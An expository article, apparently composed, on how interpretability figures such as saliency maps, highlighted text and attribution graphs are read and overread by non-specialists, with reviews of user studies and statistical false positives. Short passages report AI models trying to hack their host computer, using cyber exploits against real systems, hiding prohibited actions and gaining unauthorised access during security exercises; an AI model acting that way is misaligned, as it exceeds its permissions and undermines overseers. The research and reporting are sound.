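# Presenting interpretability evidence to non-specialists: figures, captions and overreading

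## What interpretability figures show and who reads them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but they do not write the resulting calculation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand this calculation.

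Interpretability researchers publish much of what they find as pictures, such as heat maps, grids of sample images, and diagrams of boxes and arrows. Some recent tools produce short texts instead. Officials, journalists, doctors and company directors now read these figures too, usually without the specialist training the figures require.

### Activations, neurons and features

A network consists of layers of built-in units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

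In image networks, the typical unit is a filter, a small grid of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel under it and adds the products. For example, a filter of three pixels by three might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative products cancel, and the result is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in its left and middle columns and white (1) in its right column, the result is 3. This filter fits at 98 × 98 positions in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so it produces 9,604 numbers. Arranged in the shape of the image, they form a feature map. If each value had its own colour, this map would show the vertical edges where dark changes to light. Filters in later layers do the same calculation on the feature maps of earlier layers and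 respond to more complex things, such as textures or parts of objects.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on language models, reports that one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer revises the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Some researchers call the whole list at one layer and token an "activation", but to read a heat map, a reader needs the narrower sense of one number from one unit.

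A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have mostly not found the one-to-one match between neurons and ideas that they first hoped for. They usually study features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and it may span many neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Larger networks gain more from using pairs, since *n* neurons make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand neurons. But a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, which also completes the pattern for bread, so a code like this works only if few features are active at once.

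A sparse autoencoder uses that condition. Researchers train this second network to convert a list of activations into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature, and a person or another model gives it a short name, its feature label. The candidates have proved less clear-cut than the early examples suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had read as "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection, and teams that mapped the same model reported different results.

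### The main kinds of figure

Eight kinds of figure account for most of what reaches outside readers. Each measures something fairly narrow.

- A feature map gives the activation of one filter, neuron or feature at each position of an input, usually as colour over the picture. Whether later layers did anything with those activations is a separate matter, on which the map holds no information.
- A saliency map scores how much each part of an input mattered to the output. One way to get the scores is to hide one patch of a photograph after another and record how far the network's answer moves; what the units in between computed stays out of view.
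- A grid of top-activating examples collects, from a large dataset, the few inputs on which a neuron or feature responds most strongly. Its weaker responses do not appear, and they may look quite different.
- For a synthetic feature visualisation nobody searches a dataset. A program starts from random pixels and alters them step by step to push a chosen unit's activation as high as it will go, and the resulting picture may resemble nothing the network meets in practice.
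- Highlighted text is the counterpart of the feature map for language: the shade on each token stands for a feature's activation there. Since a language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, a dark shade on one word can owe more to the preceding sentence than to the word.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to an output, with arrows for the estimated influence between them. It leaves a good deal out. In March 2025 Time quoted an admission by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts.
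- A line plot follows one feature through a conversation, with the text running along the bottom and the activation up the side. It dates a rise without explaining it, and it cannot show whether the feature tracks something about the model or merely the subject under discussion.
- A text readout consists of words or sentences that a tool produces from activations. In the method of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes a list of activations in prose and another copy tries to rebuild the list from the prose alone. Training rewards a close match; it does not check the sentences for truth, and some of them are false.

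### Observing and intervening

Researchers can make most of these figures by observation, which means recording activations without changing anything. In an intervention, the researcher removes, amplifies or replaces an activation and looks at what happens to the output. Lincroft and colleagues say that observation reveals what a model represents and intervention reveals what it uses. These can differ because a network may hold information that plays no part in its answer.

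A standard example of activation patching takes three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations were enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

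An intervention can also test a more surprising reading. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity related to "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line. This looked like planning, but from observation alone, the activity might have had no effect on the line. Time reported that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed a feature for the rhyme itself, it ended in "jaguar".

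Blocking a feature sometimes has the opposite effect from the one its label suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic examined cases in which a model tried to hack the computer it was running on while features for security risks and unsafe code were active. When Anthropic blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, probably because they had been contributing to the reasoning that held it back. A reader of highlighted text might well conclude that the features drove the behaviour and that blocking them would make the model safer.

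Interventions also have limits. A successful swap proves that some activations can produce a behaviour in the case tested, but the model may have other ways of producing it. Swaps can also fail. *J-Space* (2026), an article about an Anthropic method for reading words off activations, describes experiments in which researchers replaced one internal concept with another, such as France with China, and then asked the model about capitals, languages or continents. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. These results are good evidence that the model uses the concept, but weak evidence that changing the concept reliably changes the answer.

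### Who the readers are and what they decide

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) sorts the audiences for interpretability by the decisions they face. Clinicians and other domain experts have to check a system's reasoning against their own knowledge and decide how it fits into their work. A radiologist needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, and a list of active pixels is not enough to tell. End users need a reason in ordinary language to decide, case by case, whether to trust an answer or override it. Policymakers and auditors enforce rules on compliance and transparency, and Orgad and colleagues think they need summaries of a whole system. Nearly all the figures listed above concern one unit or one input, so they serve this last group poorly.

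Journalists and company boards also read what a laboratory makes public. Journalists decide whether a finding is news and how much to claim for it in a headline. Some announced in headlines about the method in *J-Space* that Anthropic had found consciousness, which the experiments do not establish. Company boards decide whether to release a model, delay it or pay for more tests. Neither group can be expected to know the field's conventions, and even a heat map may need explaining. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, ten rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heat maps.

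Demand for figures that non-specialists can read has grown with the number of incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include cases in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to hide actions that their instructions prohibited. Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended).

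In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. A summary table rates the conduct of three models in colours from red, for more concerning, to green. Two of its cells rest on interpretability evidence. Both are orange, and both use the phrase "weakly suggests" to describe what the evidence shows about what went on inside the model. A reader in a hurry will notice the colour before the word "weakly".

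The same assessment corrects an earlier one. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about belief based only on what the model had written in its reasoning. Readers of figures take the same step from a visible trace to a confident statement about an inner state, although no figure caused the error in this case.

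### Overreading and the brain-scan comparison

Overreading a figure means drawing a stronger conclusion from it than the underlying evidence supports. Suppose researchers propose that a feature in a chatbot detects deceit, and they publish a line plot in which the feature's activity rises sharply halfway through a conversation with a customer. A board member at the company sees the plot and concludes that the chatbot lied. But the researchers measured only that the feature was more active in the second half. It may have become more active because the customer started complaining about a dishonest builder. Or the chatbot may have written something false without the feature contributing to it.

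Press coverage tends to explain such measurements by comparing them to brain scans. Fortune (2025) likened Anthropic's tracing tool to fMRI, which neuroscientists use to find which regions of the brain are active during a task. Time wrote about seeing which parts of a brain "light up", and Futurism wrote about doctors who study brain activity with MRI. Anthropic also compares Claude to the brain, writing that activations encode Claude's thoughts as neural activity does in the human brain.

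This comparison conveys the basic procedure well enough to someone who has never heard of an activation. Researchers measure activity inside a system while it performs a task and look for the parts that are more active in one task than in another. For readers who know the neuroscience, the comparison is also a warning. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review of methods that the two fields could share, notes that areas of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, and that scientists still debate whether those areas play any causal role in deception. Whether the invented deceit feature plays a causal role is also an open question until somebody intervenes on it.

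The comparison is misleading in other respects. An fMRI scan detects changes in blood oxygen, which are a blurred and indirect trace of the activity of very many cells. Researchers with full access to a network can read every activation exactly, as Time noted. They can also overwrite any activation and run the same input again, which technical and ethical limits mostly prevent in people. A reader who has a scan in mind will therefore look for uncertainty in the sharpness of the image, when the uncertainty is about what the activations mean.

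The word "neuron" can also mislead readers. A brain cell has complex chemistry and distinct working parts, while an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a function to it. A brain region exists before anyone scans it, whereas a feature is often the product of a sparse autoencoder, and another autoencoder might have divided the same activations differently. Readers looking at a brain scan already know that the person scanned thinks and feels. They can easily assume the same of a network, though the figure gives them no grounds for it.

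## How readers misread maps of a network's internals

Researchers can check whether people understand a map by asking them to predict what the network will do. Some participants see the map and others see only the input. If the map conveys how the network works, the people who saw it should predict more accurately. Most of these experiments use saliency maps, so their results apply to feature maps and highlighted features only by analogy. All three look much the same to the reader, though, with colour laid over a photograph or a sentence.

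The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and tested networks that are now old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support several of the earlier findings, but none is a direct replication, and two of the most relevant had no control group that worked without a map.

### Maps of images

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of an image classifier, a network that assigns photographs to categories. For each of 14 photographs, participants said whether the classifier would recognise a cat or a horse. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs on which the classifier had succeeded or failed. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example, with areas that supported the label in red and areas that counted against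 it in blue.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (rightly in six, wrongly in four). Participants expected the classifier to be right far more often than it was, and they foresaw fewer than half of its mistakes, though the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for these.

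The maps changed what people noticed. Participants who had seen them more often named a horse's legs, tail or outline as something the classifier responded to, while those who had not more often named colour or background. This knowledge is useful but incomplete. Lighting and contrast can also affect a classifier, but saliency maps usually leave them out because they are properties of the whole image rather than of particular pixels. When the classifier had missed an animal, the map was nearly blank because there was little supporting evidence to colour in.

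In another early experiment, maps made people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options, four of which the researchers had drawn at random. Workers picked the right option 73% of the time when they also saw five maps of each photograph, made by three methods, and 81% of the time without them. Because most of the workers had taken part in both conditions, Shen and Huang ran a stricter version with new photographs and separate groups. The scores were 63% with maps and 73% without.

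In the stricter version, the maps hurt performance most where the classifier had confused two things that look alike (66% with maps, 84% without) or had relied on the surroundings (41% with maps, 59% without). In one example of the second kind, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", though there was no curtain. Shen and Huang suggest several possible reasons, including that the maps were poor or the format unsuitable. People may also be able to spot a lookalike among random words without help, and seeing five maps at once may have distracted them.

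Few users will ever have to guess a wrong label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a task closer to ordinary use. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw one of three heat maps. Grad-CAM computes its map from activity in a late layer of the network, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. The third map came from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and has no connection with the classifier. Another group saw three similar photographs from the classifier's training data. The researchers selected the images so that about two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

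| What participants saw besides the photograph and label | Correct decisions, everyday images | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

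On everyday images, no heat map did significantly better than another, even though one of them ignored the classifier. Showing people similar photographs worked best. On dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart, similar photographs and one of the heat maps lowered accuracy.

Maps did help in one case, which these averages don't show. A third of the images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the classifier fail. On unaltered everyday images, weighted to match how often easy and hard ones occur, people who saw only the confidence score made the right decision 84.8% of the time, and the best group with heat maps reached 88.8%. But on altered dog photographs, any visual explanation tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong answer. The heat maps for these photographs often covered a broad part of the dog's body without highlighting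 anything that distinguishes one breed from another.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday-image task with eleven machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM heat maps judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, and the six who used similar photographs judged 76.7% correctly. The gap between the formats is uncertain with so few people, but there is no sign that experts read heat maps especially well.

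Perhaps the maps are at fault and better ones would help. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They asked 43 people with some experience of machine learning to compare two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from wrongly labelled photographs and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. For each of 12 new photographs, participants chose the classifier more likely to be right. Depending on their group, they saw no map, a map from one of two standard methods, or an artificial map whose highlighting followed simple rules and was designed to always indicate the correct choice.

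Participants who had the ideal, artificial map throughout chose correctly between classifiers 75.6% of the time, against 67.8% for those with no map. When the two groups predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's answer, they scored 68.1% and 56.9%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Each group had only about six people, so the map may well have helped by an amount that the study was too small to confirm. Still, participants who understood the rules behind the map should have scored close to 100% when choosing between classifiers, and those who had it did not.

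According to the paper's summary, explanations also helped people describe the models more accurately. The artificial map did help in one task, where 41.7% of those who had it mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those with no map and 12.5% of those with standard maps. In the blurring task, participants without maps did better. Blurring did not change the classifier's "no" answers, and 83.3% of participants without maps noticed this, compared with 33.3% of those with the artificial map and 12.5% of those with standard maps. One participant with a Grad-CAM map wrote instead that the classifier "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

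Larger recent studies have found similar results. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which cuts out whole sections of a photograph, and Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces edges. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 categories, they looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often the classifier got that category right, and predicted its success on six more photographs. Grad-CAM users' estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, and those of the other groups by 20 to 21. Even the Grad-CAM users' predictions were wrong for 37% of the additional photographs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Yet after some instruction and two practice rounds, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier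 with such maps.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed two complications of all the photograph studies, imperfect maps and people's own ability to recognise a cat. They drew line charts full of random bumps and dips and added one more bump or dip to each. An added bump put the chart in class A, and an added dip put it in class B. They told 200 participants that these classes were an AI's decisions. A heat map marked the added bump or dip, either exactly or shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight was in the right place. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

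| Share of highlight in the right place | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would produce 50%, so maps that were 70% correct were nearly useless. Of the 51 people with exact maps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts, but many of the rest stayed near chance. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Of those with exact maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% of those with the two least accurate maps. This suggests that asking readers whether a figure was clear is a poor way to test whether they understood it.

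### Maps of text

Readers of highlighted text have another difficulty, because longer words get larger patches of colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They told 50 online workers that a model was judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Each worker saw 150 short sentences with the words shaded in red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random. Anyone who took the colours at face value would therefore rate each word by its shade alone.

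Shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell for longer words. Words in short sentences and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also received higher ratings. Ratings rose gradually during the session. Workers also compared the shades within a sentence, so they rated the same red lower when it was next to a darker one. Some also considered which words they thought should matter. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why punctuation would be important.

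The effect of word length has replicated well. Schuff and colleagues found it again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw shades computed from a real model. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) also found it in both experiments of *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, which used sentences from Wikipedia and 100 participants in total.

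That study was mainly about how neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. When the shades were random, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, probably because people read the two as a unit. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important by contrast. Neighbours also affected the ratings when the shades came from a real method, but left and right neighbours had different effects.

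Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. First, they used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate, then made those words paler and the underrated words darker. This stopped the ratings from gradually rising during the session, but it replaced the distortion from word length with another that was just as bad. Second, they moved the scores out of the text and into a bar chart, where every word has the same space and each bar has a fixed top and bottom. This eliminated the effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained after both corrections, including the tendency to judge a word by its rank in the sentence.

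For some questions, word highlights may be the wrong format. Genuine and fake product reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the words that influence a fake-review detector often mean little to a person. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then had a language model write explanations in those terms, such as whether the reviewer described a believable experience. In a test with 166 participants, people rated the written explanations above highlights for understandability, satisfaction, trust and help with decisions. However, text that matches how people already think about fake reviews will seem clear to them whether or not the detector works that way, and Baer and colleagues found that people's sense of understanding is a poor guide to their actual understanding unless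 the explanation is correct.

### Five reading errors

Readers can make five distinct errors with such figures. The invented deceit feature, whose activity rose halfway through a customer's conversation with a chatbot, can illustrate all five.

- Taking location for reason. A map marks a place in the input, and the reader supplies the explanation. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, even an exact map did not reveal that a bump meant one class and a dip the other, and 23 participants could describe the AI's rule only by referring to the highlighted areas. If the invented feature is most active on the word "guarantee", it might be responding to a promise, to legal language or to the topic of building work.
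- Taking brightness for certainty. Strong colour means a high number on whatever scale the researchers picked. Jacovi and colleagues, for example, gave full colour to a score of 0.405 because it was the largest in their data. Dark shading from the invented feature would mean high activation. It would not mean that the chatbot was probably lying, or that anyone was sure of the feature's label. None of the experiments above tested this error directly, so how common it is remains unclear.
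- Taking plausibility for accuracy. People tend to believe a map that marks what they would have looked at themselves. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants who saw implausible explanations underestimated an image classifier's accuracy, compared with those who saw plausible ones. Plausible maps are easy to make: a program that knew nothing about the classifier produced some for Nguyen and colleagues. Readers who expect deceit to involve promises would probably find the invented feature convincing if it responded to "I promise", even if it responded to many honest promises too.
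- Taking one case for the rule. Each saliency map concerns a single input. Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people 12 examples per prediction, and they still struggled with new photographs, where the same ear or leg might appear at a different angle or size. One conversation in which the invented feature becomes active is even weaker grounds for a claim about the chatbot in general.
- Taking correlation for cause. The invented feature might accompany false statements without contributing to them, or even help to hold them back, as Anthropic's features for unsafe code probably did with hacking.

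### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

All five errors are about what people read into a figure's content. A more worrying possibility is that a scientific-looking picture makes people believe whatever text comes with it. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles that contained bad arguments. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same brain region, which mistakes correlation for cause. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

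The result became well known, but Robert Michael and colleagues could not replicate it when they tried to build on it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), they reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. After combining their data with the original, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. These replications are far better evidence than the original study, but they repeated only one of McCabe and Castel's experiments, which used a news story about detecting criminals with brain scans, so they do not rule out an effect in other settings.

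Research on network maps mostly fits the sceptical result. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants with maps were no more confident in their predictions than participants without. Kares and colleagues found no difference in trust between three kinds of map that look nothing alike. They also cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation or random explanations found an increase in trust. Maps can even justifiably reduce trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing the maps.

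The brain images were close to decoration, since a reader could follow the article without them, but a map of a network is usually the evidence itself, and people rely on it. The workers in Schuff and colleagues' study followed the shading closely even though it was random. Lai and Tan, in a study that Alqaraawi and colleagues cite, found that highlighting words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. So a network map may mislead readers even if pictures in general have no special power to persuade, because the map is their only way to see what the network did.

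Replacing the picture with text would not be safer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Participants accepted more of a language model's answers when they could read its reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only in favour of the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. A board that received a paragraph about the invented deceit feature instead of a line plot could be misled just as easily if the paragraph gave only the evidence that the feature detects deceit.

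## Settling what the evidence supports before drawing it

Researchers can prevent some of these misreadings by writing the claim in one sentence and checking that their experiment supports it before they draw anything. A heat map or line plot contains no verb, so readers have to supply one. If the researchers have not settled whether a feature "responds to" deceit, "detects" it or "causes" it, a board member may well choose the strongest verb.

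### The claim in one sentence

Suppose the invented deceit feature comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of the company's chatbot. Researchers run 10,000 passages from the chatbot's conversations through the autoencoder, and the feature fires (has an activation above zero) on 400 of them, or 4%. The researchers read some of the passages with the highest activations, find broken promises and cover stories, and propose the label "deceit".

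The count of 400 shows only how often the feature fires. It would be the same if the feature responded to complaints about builders rather than to deceit. So the researchers also score the feature on a separate set of passages that people have sorted into deceitful and honest. The score measures how well the feature's activation separates the two groups.

A good summary of this work is "In this chatbot, the feature is more active on passages that people judged deceitful than on passages they judged honest." It names the network, the inputs, the measurement and the comparison, and "is more active" describes only what the test measured. "The chatbot has a lie detector" is a poor summary because it claims more than the test showed.

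In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, for instance because a paper used "encodes" for the result of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues call these potential gaps, since specialists may use such verbs loosely out of habit. Outside readers, unaware of this habit, will give the verbs their ordinary meaning.

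### Five strengths of claim

| Claim | Test it needs | Wording for the invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be read from the activations | Train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and check it on new passages | "A probe can tell deceitful from honest passages using the chatbot's activations" |
| The feature responds to the concept | Compare new passages that contain the concept with similar ones that do not | "The feature is more active on deceitful passages than on honest passages about the same topics" |
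| The network uses it | Remove the feature and compare the damage with that from removing other features | "Without this feature, the chatbot is worse at spotting deceit" |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Raise or lower the activation and compare with random changes of equal size | "Raising this feature makes the chatbot accuse customers of lying more often" |
| This holds beyond the tested inputs | Repeat the tests on new topics and kinds of prompt | "The effect also appears in conversations about insurance and travel" |

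Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, a model declining a request. If activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can write that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. An intervention can establish an effect on refusals but, like the activation swaps described earlier, cannot prove that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

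Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran several tests on five attention heads that seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. Switching off these five typically cut the probability of the correct answer to about 15% of its former value, compared with about 62% for the worst-affected other type of prompt. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

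Quirke's test does not support the claim that this head carries an instruction to add. Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the addition prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as probable. But copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect of this kind, about 3.8 times, so the copy had carried over general context rather than an instruction to add. No head passed every test, though Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and other components may carry the instruction.

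An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed activations along a direction that seemed to represent a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. The behaviour changed in the same way when they activated a direction at right angles to the first. Showing that changing a direction changes behaviour therefore does not establish that the network uses that direction.

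Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they failed. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section dedicated to such assumptions, and five treated a score for how well an explanation matched the model as if it established the cause. They picked the ten by hand, so the count is weak evidence about the whole field. Their larger audit of 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, which wouldn't be expected to include a section on assumptions. The proposal is still sensible, and a board paper can meet it in two sentences: "We assume that removing this feature removed nothing else. We checked this by removing 50 other features of similar size."

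### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal had a statistically significant relationship with the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. If one volume in a thousand looks responsive by chance, a scan with 50,000 volumes will contain about 50 false discoveries.

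In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (posted December 2025, since revised), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability also produces false positives. In their simplest demonstration, they gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A chart of either result would look like evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment.

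The likely explanation is that even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations. The probe learns which activations go with which label, and the network contributes only a consistent scrambling of its input.

Multiple testing was the salmon's whole problem, but Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has four:

- Estimation error. With a different 10,000 passages, the invented feature might fire on 350 or 450, and its score would shift too.
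- Poor fit. Perhaps no explanation of the chosen kind is good enough. If the chatbot represents deceit by hundreds of features together, the best single feature will still miss most of it.
- Several explanations that fit equally well. The data may support "deceit", "broken agreements" and "excuses" to the same degree.
- A measured quantity that does not match the claim. The researchers measure how well the feature separates passages, then write that it controls what the chatbot says.

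Méloux and colleagues attribute the problem to the existence of several equally good explanations, and they show how it arises with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Removing A by setting it to 0 does not change the output, because B still copies X. Removing B instead has no effect either. One analyst can therefore report that A produces the behaviour, another can report that B does, and both explanations reproduce the output. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple.

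A different intervention distinguishes between the candidate explanations. Keeping X at 0 and forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which B alone can't explain. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so the correct explanation includes both units. In a large network, researchers seldom know in advance which intervention will do this. Until they find one, a diagram that shows only A is misleading even though all the numbers behind it are correct.

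The paper's workflow for reporting a finding, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

1. Specify the behaviour and inputs to explain, the kinds of explanation under consideration and the measure of error.
2. Report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it does not, report all those that fit.
4. Report how far the result varies with the data, the random starting point and the choices made in the analysis.
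5. Run null comparisons, which repeat the analysis where the claimed structure cannot exist, for example on a network with random weights or on shuffled labels.
6. State whether the claim describes, predicts or concerns causes, what it assumes and which alternatives remain open.

This need not cost much. Several null comparisons require no retraining and only one run of the network per input, or less.

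Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework because it generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Most features begin as something a researcher noticed while browsing, and running a full set of controls at that stage would waste effort. The exemption is hard to defend once a figure from such work goes to a board, because readers there will take it for a finding. Researchers should then either run the tests or label the figure as a hypothesis. The framework also leaves out studies of what people understand from an explanation, so a figure could pass all six steps and still confuse its readers.

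Other researchers disagree with the statistical approach for different reasons. Some expect better methods to fix these failures one at a time. Méloux and colleagues point out that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the size of probes, have been statistical, even if they weren't described that way. Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it, but they too need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which fails in the case of A and B. Still others propose treating explanations purely as descriptive statistics, without causes. That works for claims about correlation, but many interpretability claims are causal.

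The most practical objection comes from engineers who judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. Méloux and colleagues reply that a dead salmon can also pass a test of usefulness if the test includes no null comparison. The two sides are close, because an engineer who shows that a tool beats a simple baseline on new cases has already done much of what Méloux and colleagues ask for.

### What null comparisons did to three probing results

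Méloux and colleagues also compared trained networks with 100 random ones on three tasks. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did. The comparison isolates what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token, and survives passing through random layers.

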